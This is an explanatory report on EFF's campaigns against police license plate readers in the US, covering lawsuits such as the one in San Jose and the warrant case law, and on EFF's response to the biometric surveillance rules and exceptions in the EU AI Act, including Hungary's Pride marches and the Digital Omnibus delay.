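In 2012 EFF and the ACLU of Southern California asked the Los Angeles police and sheriff's departments for one week of plate scans. The agencies refused, saying the scans were investigative records, which California law lets police withhold, and the two groups sued. In 2017 the California Supreme Court ruled that scans of millions of ordinary drivers are not investigative records, because police collect them without suspecting anyone. But the court also recognized that publishing the raw data would expose those drivers' movements, and it sent the case back to a lower court to consider ways of hiding their identities. Two of EFF's aims conflicted in this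 case, because the data that would best show the public how the system works is also data EFF wants nobody to have.

EFF also analyzed scans from departments that did release them. In 2015 Jeremy Gillula and Dave Maass of EFF mapped data from Oakland and found that police scanned disproportionately in lower-income areas and communities of color. In 2018 EFF and the records-request service MuckRock published figures from about 200 agencies, which had made 2.5 billion scans in two years. On average, 99.5 percent of the scans were of cars not on a hot list at the time. That figure supports EFF's description of the system as indiscriminate, but it doesn't measure usefulness, because a scan with no match may later help solve a crime.

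Officers enter a reason for each search they run in Flock's system, and Flock logs it. In 2025 EFF studied the logs of about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that more than 50 agencies had together run hundreds of searches connected to protests. Schwartz and Cao (2026), in *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*, add that officers used plate data to profile Romani people and to find immigrants for deportation.

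Hundreds of searches are a tiny share of 12 million, but the logs understate the problem because officers can give vague reasons for a search. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) recounts that one Oklahoma deputy typed "traffic violation" before he had seen one.

Even when officers log a specific reason for a search, its purpose can be disputed. In May 2025 authorities in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman they said had given herself an abortion. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Sheriff Adam King said her family feared for her life and officers wanted to get her medical care. Records EFF published that October showed that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. Officers may have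 had both motives. But the search reached cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal, and no judge had to approve it.

### The San Jose lawsuit

In November 2025, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose over its automated license plate readers (ALPRs) on behalf of two nonprofits, the Services, Immigrant Rights and Education Network (SIREN) and the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). The city had 474 of the cameras, and more than 1,000 police employees could search their data, according to Reason's *San Jose's 'Creepy' and 'Deeply Intrusive' ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026). EFF says officers make over 100,000 searches a year. Three of the cameras are on the roads outside an immigration law firm.

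The plaintiffs argue that searching the records without a warrant violates the California Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and its guarantee of privacy. In 404 Media's *ACLU and EFF Sue a City Blanketed With Flock Surveillance Cameras*, EFF's Andrew Crocker said they chose state law partly because California courts have read the state's search clause as stronger than the Fourth Amendment. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to remove the cameras. In March 2026 the city council put new limits on the system, but CAIR said these still allowed warrantless searches.

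On October 2, 2026, Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the case before trial. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that he followed an earlier California appeals court ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. The city had argued that its network works like ordinary surveillance cameras. EFF lawyer Saira Hussain compared it to cell phone tracking, because both can reveal intimate details of a person's life. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reported in late November that the plaintiffs are appealing.

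### Does a search of plate records need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment limits government "searches", and courts usually ask whether the police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that a driver has no such expectation for a trip on public roads, which anyone could watch. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant for a long record of a phone's location, because it reveals all of a person's movements. The Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to Google's location histories in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Judges now have to decide whether a month of license plate scans is more like a single trip or a phone's location history.

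Most courts have ruled that police use of license plate readers is not a search. The federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled this way in March (Smith 2026). In January, a federal court reached the same result on the citywide network in Norfolk, Virginia, and noted that courts had "almost uniformly" ruled this way (*Schmidt v Norfolk* 2026).

The best-known exception came on October 1, 2026, one day before EFF lost in San Jose. Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out plate evidence against Melisa Kyle, a defendant in a methamphetamine case. A deputy had looked up Kyle's car because it had California plates and received a month of records with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* and called the practice "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme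 Court's digital evidence*). Her decision doesn't bind other courts, and in late November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected her reasoning, according to Sanders. Lewis wrote that a plate reader provides only "a snapshot" of a car's location, and that he could not rule on what Flock's network might become.

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. In 2024, a court found no search where police had obtained three photographs of a car in 30 days. Kyle's fifty or so sightings are far more, but still fewer than two a day, while the phone records in *Carpenter* averaged about 100 location points a day. Lewis's description fits a sparse network better than it fits San Jose, where Crocker says anyone driving is likely to pass a camera many times a day. If judges consider only the cameras that exist today, they may approve each expansion without ever ruling on the network as a whole.

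The next important ruling may come from the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Lawrence Sturdivant, charged in a series of robberies, wants the court to exclude license plate reader records that police obtained without a warrant. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio refused to exclude them but called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question." EFF and the ACLU filed an amicus brief supporting a warrant requirement on November 9 (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

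### What police would lose

Police and Flock say the cameras recover stolen cars, find missing people and solve violent crimes. Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told KTVU that public safety "moves backwards" when a city removes the cameras (*Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*).

Plate data has almost certainly helped in particular cases, but its overall effect is much less certain. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders cite research on car thefts. For other crimes, Tokson links to a police trade site's list of seven solved cases, which can't show how many police would have solved anyway. Flock claimed in 2024 that its technology helps solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, but an academic who oversaw the study behind that claim later said the police data were too incomplete for meaningful analysis.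 In an earlier randomized trial in two Virginia jurisdictions, Lum and colleagues (2011) found that patrols with plate readers did not measurably reduce crime. But they tested a few readers on patrol cars, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of hundreds of fixed cameras.

Under a warrant rule for stored records, officers could still receive hot-list alerts about stolen cars, and courts normally excuse police from getting a warrant in an emergency, such as a search for someone in danger. The rule would hinder the early stages of an investigation, when a detective has a lead but not yet the probable cause a judge requires. Removing the cameras would end the alerts too. A state can keep the alerts without a long-term record, as New Hampshire does by requiring police to delete scans within three minutes unless they match a hot list.

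### Limits or removal?

EFF now wants license plate readers removed, and limits on any that remain. Early on, it sought disclosure and rules, including a 2015 California law that restricts how agencies share plate data. By 2025, while Cohn still led the group, it was helping residents persuade cities to reject the cameras altogether. In *Local Communities Are Winning Against ALPR Surveillance*, Hamid (2025) celebrated campaigns in Austin, Cambridge and Eugene.

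EFF made this its formal policy in August 2026, after Ozer had taken over. It called plate readers "irredeemably harmful" and said that mass collection of drivers' locations should not exist. The policy exempts conventional red-light and speed cameras that keep no data on uninvolved drivers. In the meantime, EFF asks courts and legislatures to require warrants and deletion deadlines, but Schwartz and Cao write that a warrant requirement "would not make mass surveillance acceptable".

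The two demands are compatible, but they need different arguments. Evidence of officers stalking women or searching for protesters supports warrants, audits and punishment. To justify removal, EFF must argue that the record is dangerous even when officers follow the rules, because a later government could use it differently. Cohn made the same argument about "turnkey totalitarianism". New Hampshire's three-minute retention limit would address most of that concern without removing any cameras, if police obeyed it and vendors kept no copies.

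EFF has had more success with cities than with judges. More than 80 cities have canceled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them, Tokson reports. Mountain View, near San Jose, ended its contract after police found that Flock had given federal agencies access to the city's data without permission. Flock says it does not share data with federal authorities. In September 2026 San Francisco kept its cameras and promised safeguards. Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) called the safeguards inadequate in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*. In November voters in a couple of communities rejected the cameras in ballot measures, Lipton (2026) reports in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*.

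## What does EFF want from the EU AI Act's biometric rules?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers all 27 member states, whereas American cities have banned police surveillance tools one at a time, and some have reversed their bans. The Act forbids some uses of AI and sets conditions on others that it classes as high-risk. EFF argues that the Act's exceptions for police could undo much of its protection, and it wants national governments to ban biometric surveillance themselves.

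### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 contains the Act's prohibitions, and those on surveillance have applied since February 2, 2025. The most disputed one restricts remote biometric identification, the Act's term for identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Unless one of three exceptions applies, police may not do this in real time in publicly accessible places, for instance by checking everyone who passes a street camera against a watchlist.

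Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not stop police and border guards from using such AI. It also bans using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, religion, union membership or sexual orientation, with an exception for categorizing biometric data in law enforcement.

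The Act bans assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime only if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. A police department could argue that the ban doesn't apply because an officer's judgment also went into the score. The Act also permits software that helps officers assess someone's involvement in a crime when the officers already have objective facts linked to that crime. Forecasts of where crime will happen, which Santa Cruz banned, remain legal because they do not assess individuals.

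### When police may still search faces

Police can use live identification to look for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. They can also use it to find suspects in crimes on the Act's list that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and terrorism, but also sabotage and environmental crime.

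Each of these exceptions applies only in member states that pass a law allowing it, and a state may allow fewer purposes or none. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results. They may not take action against anyone based on a match alone, which is close to the rule Judge Meredith drew from the US Constitution in the Osorio case.

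European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that includes EFF, looked for ways to narrow these exceptions further in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). The Act lets police use live identification only to "confirm the identity" of the person they are targeting. EDRi interprets this to mean that officers must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out searches without a specific person in mind. This reading is plausible, but EDRi is campaigning for tighter limits.

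The rules for recorded footage are much looser. The Act treats biometric searches of it as high-risk but doesn't ban them, and it doesn't limit them to a list of serious crimes, so police can use them for any criminal offense. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, officers searching for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorization beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no authorization when they are first trying to identify a potential suspect from objective facts tied to the offense. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a specific missing person are illegal.

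The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. An intelligence agency could therefore run a live system that Article 5 bars the police from using, although it would still have to respect European human rights law. EDRi calls this exemption a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and cites the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's (ECNL) argument that the EU treaties do not allow such a blanket exception.

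### A march filmed today and searched next week

Suppose police film a march of 5,000 people, during which someone smashes a shop window. If officers matched faces during the march, they would break Article 5, because vandalism is not on the list of serious crimes. That ban would not apply if they matched the faces a week later. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the German firm DATUREX, bars police from using "minor delays" to evade the rules on live matching, but a week is more than a minor delay.

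Officers could take a frame showing the window-breaker's face and run a one-to-many search of police mugshots. The video ties that face to the offense, so they would need no authorization under Article 26. If the search produced a name and they wanted to trace that person through the rest of the footage, they would have to request authorization within 48 hours. They could not lawfully identify all 5,000 marchers, since nothing links most of them to a crime.

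These distinctions are clear in the text but harder to enforce. To trace one person through hours of footage, the software has to compare that person's face with every other face it detects. Officers then have most of what they need to name the other marchers, and only the rule prevents them from doing so. A government can also weaken the rule by making it a crime to attend the march, because police can then link everyone in the crowd to a crime.

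### Why the exceptions exist

The European Parliament had wanted a stricter law. In June 2023 it backed a total ban on live identification in public, as EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) describes. Its version would have let police search recorded footage only with a judge's authorization, and would have barred police and border authorities from using emotion recognition. By then, EDRi's Reclaim Your Face campaign to end biometric mass surveillance had the support of eighty organizations and a quarter of a million people.

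The overall vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The separate votes on biometrics were closer, with majorities between 38 and 94. Citing public safety, the center-right European People's Party tried to remove or weaken the ban on live face recognition but failed.

Parliament then negotiated with the Council, which represents the member states' governments and wanted even wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed in 2021. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported that in December 2023, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed to let police use remote biometric identification under certain conditions. Parliament passed the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024)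 was disappointed that the text lacked complete bans.

The argument for the exceptions is public safety, and the purposes in Article 5 show which emergencies the governments had in mind. If someone abducts a child and police have a photo, a live search at train stations might find the child within hours, whereas searching recordings the next day would be too late. A false alert might delay a stranger for a few minutes. This argument is much stronger than the general claim that face recognition helps solve crimes.

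EDRi replies that police routinely use terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance, a point it takes from the EU's data protection supervisor. Nobody knows where an abducted child will turn up, so a city that wants to use the exception has a reason to install cameras everywhere beforehand. Article 5 limits where and for how long police may run a search, but it doesn't stop a city from building the camera network. Austria also objected that the final exceptions were "too far-reaching", and Germany had opposed the Council's broad position during the negotiations.

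EFF belongs to EDRi, but membership does not commit it to all of its allies' demands. In AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, 53 groups asked for a ban that would also cover private companies. EFF opposes such a ban in the United States, where it prefers a rule requiring consent.

### EFF's recommendations

EFF set out its own position in *A Fundamental-Rights Centered EU Digital Policy* (2024), its recommendations for the EU's 2024–2029 term. The document deals with biometrics in two short passages. In the first, EFF warns that exceptions for police "risk undermining key safeguards", including the limits on face recognition and predictive policing. EFF also asks for strong enforcement and says machine learning is generally unfit for decisions that affect a person's rights.

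In the second passage, EFF calls on member states to ban biometric surveillance under national law. They can do this without amending the AI Act, since Articles 5 and 26 both allow stricter national rules. A ban on live identification would change little at first, because police cannot use it until their country passes a law permitting it. But a later government would have to repeal the ban before it could authorize live identification. A ban on searching recorded footage would matter more, since the Act allows most of those searches.

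The drawback is that campaigners would have to win in up to 27 countries, and lawmakers can quickly reverse a ban, as they did in New Orleans and Virginia. EFF also doesn't define "biometric surveillance" in the document. It opposes all government face recognition in the United States, so it presumably wants to stop even a search for one suspect's face. But a European government could ban only live face recognition and say it had followed EFF's advice.

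EFF also asks EU agencies to refrain from biometric surveillance, especially at borders. According to EDRi, the Act's definition of a publicly accessible space leaves out borders and migration detention centers, so the ban on live identification doesn't protect people there. National bans would not bind EU agencies, much as San Francisco's ban does not bind ICE.

### Hungary's Pride marches

Two days after the bans took effect, the Commission published *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities rely on them. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, used them for its own overview, *Prohibited practices*.

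A serious test of the rules came within weeks. On March 18, 2025, Hungary's parliament effectively banned LGBTQ demonstrations, made attending one an infraction (a minor offense), and gave police a legal basis for using face recognition against participants. The legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* argues that the changes also breach the AI Act. Seventeen EU countries called on Hungary to revise the measures, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance*, while the Commission looked into the law.

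In June 2025, two days before Budapest Pride, EFF joined EDRi and nearly 50 other groups in urging the Commission to act. EFF said that Hungary planned to identify marchers with real-time face recognition and called this a "flagrant violation" of fundamental rights. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* estimated that a record 200,000 to 300,000 people marched, and Human Rights Watch's *Budapest Pride 2025* (2025) argued that the government's attacks drew more people out. Some people may still have stayed home because of the cameras, but the turnout figure isn't enough to tell how many.

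Hungarian police would almost certainly violate Article 5 if they identified marchers live, because an infraction falls far short of a crime with a four-year sentence. Article 5 would not apply if they waited a week and searched the recordings. Article 26 would probably forbid that search, since an infraction is arguably not a criminal offense, but that article is not yet in force, so opponents would have to rely on data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

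Enforcement of Article 5 has also been slow. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2025, but about six months later they had announced no action, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

### The Digital Omnibus

In September 2025, 31 groups including EDRi asked the Commission to keep the AI Act on schedule, citing Hungary, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. In October, EDRi (2025) said it was alarmed that the Commission would reopen a law that was not yet fully in force.

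The EU delayed the high-risk rules anyway. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the start date of the rules for remote biometric identification and other sensitive uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The bans in Article 5 still apply.

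Police have even longer to comply, until August 2, 2030, if they already have a face recognition system when the rules begin and nobody significantly changes its design. Until then, the officers in the protest example could trace their suspect through the footage without following the Act's 48-hour rule, unless national law required something similar.

EFF criticized the wider Digital Omnibus package while it was still a proposal, mostly for its planned changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. EFF objected to a narrower definition of personal data and to new permissions for AI developers to use that data, including some sensitive data. It welcomed a plan to let people refuse tracking on all websites at once. The July regulation did not amend the GDPR.

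EFF's one brief point about the AI Act was that a delay would create "a muddled legal landscape" for businesses, which would have to comply with rules that the EU might soon pause and later revive. The new fixed dates have resolved much of that problem. EFF did not discuss the effect on police searches, where the delay most weakens the safeguards EFF had asked the EU to enforce.
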